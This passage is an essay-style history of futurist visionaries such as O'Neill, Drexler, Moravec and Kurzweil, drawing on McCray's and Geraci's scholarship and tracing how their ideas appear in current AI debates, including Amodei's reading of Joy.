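McCray traces Drexler's following to the 1970s. He calls people like Drexler "visioneers", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer", because they promote a vision of a transformed society and support it with detailed technical designs. Many of them were reacting to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report warning that the world would run out of resources. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, responded with plans for space colonies and estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion.

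Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant and wrote about asteroid mining and solar sails. He was also active in the L5 Society, a club for supporters of space colonies. The club never had more than about 5,000 members, of whom over two thirds were under 35 and about 70 percent had college degrees. Foresight recruited its first members from this movement and later raised money in Silicon Valley. Jim Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped start Foresight, described a typical donor as a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and gave a few thousand.

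McCray has good evidence for this, including personal papers, membership figures and the recollections of people who took part. It shows who supported Drexler, who funded him, and why he worked largely outside the usual system of grants and peer review, which helps explain the chemists' distrust. Skeptic's summary of McCray's book describes how O'Neill and Drexler struggled against labels such as "fringe" and "pseudoscience". McCray's account fits Moravec less well, because he held a university post and built robots.

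Geraci looks at the content of the predictions instead. In an earlier paper, Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, and the same three in popular books on robotics:

| Religious element | Version in Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | Frustration with slow, forgetful brains that die |
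| A heavenly new world | A universe of thinking machines and virtual worlds |
| Purified bodies to live in it | Minds copied into machines |

The parallels are close. Moravec even expected future minds to simulate dead people so accurately that those people would live again. But similar ideas can arise separately. Anyone who fears death and believes that the mind is a program has an obvious reason to want a copy of their own mind, with or without a religious background. Gray goo also fits the pattern badly, because nobody is saved in that scenario.

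Geraci compares the West with Japan to test whether culture makes a difference. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. This suggests that religious traditions affect how people receive machines, although Japan also differs from the United States in its industry and labour relations.

Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 percent had read at least one of these books, usually by Moravec or Kurzweil. The website robots.net and others promoted the survey to hobbyists, so the result may not hold for roboticists in general, and respondents who had read the books did not necessarily believe them. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed such claims before. The books seem to have influenced how the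 public thinks about robots much more than how engineers build them.

Geraci suggests in a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, that the resemblance to religion also makes the predictions less likely, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Moravec and Kurzweil answer by pointing to trends in technology, and here they have the better argument. A writer's hopes are a good reason to check a forecast carefully, but Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware came true regardless of why he made it.

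### The early authors in the current debate

Critics of the AI industry still use Moravec to explain its ambitions. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, traces the dream of escaping the body through technology to Moravec and Kurzweil and their "more contemporary emissaries", and cites Geraci's work on religion. Drexler's nanorobots now appear mainly in Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence could do without human factories.

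In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei quoted Joy's essay at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He was interested in the second step of Joy's argument, that destructive power might come within reach of individuals. His main example was biology, where AI could give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. He did not accept relinquishment, writing that stopping AI development was untenable because other companies or authoritarian countries would continue. Vinge had made a similar argument against a ban in 1993. By September Amodei was asking all the leading developers to slow down together.
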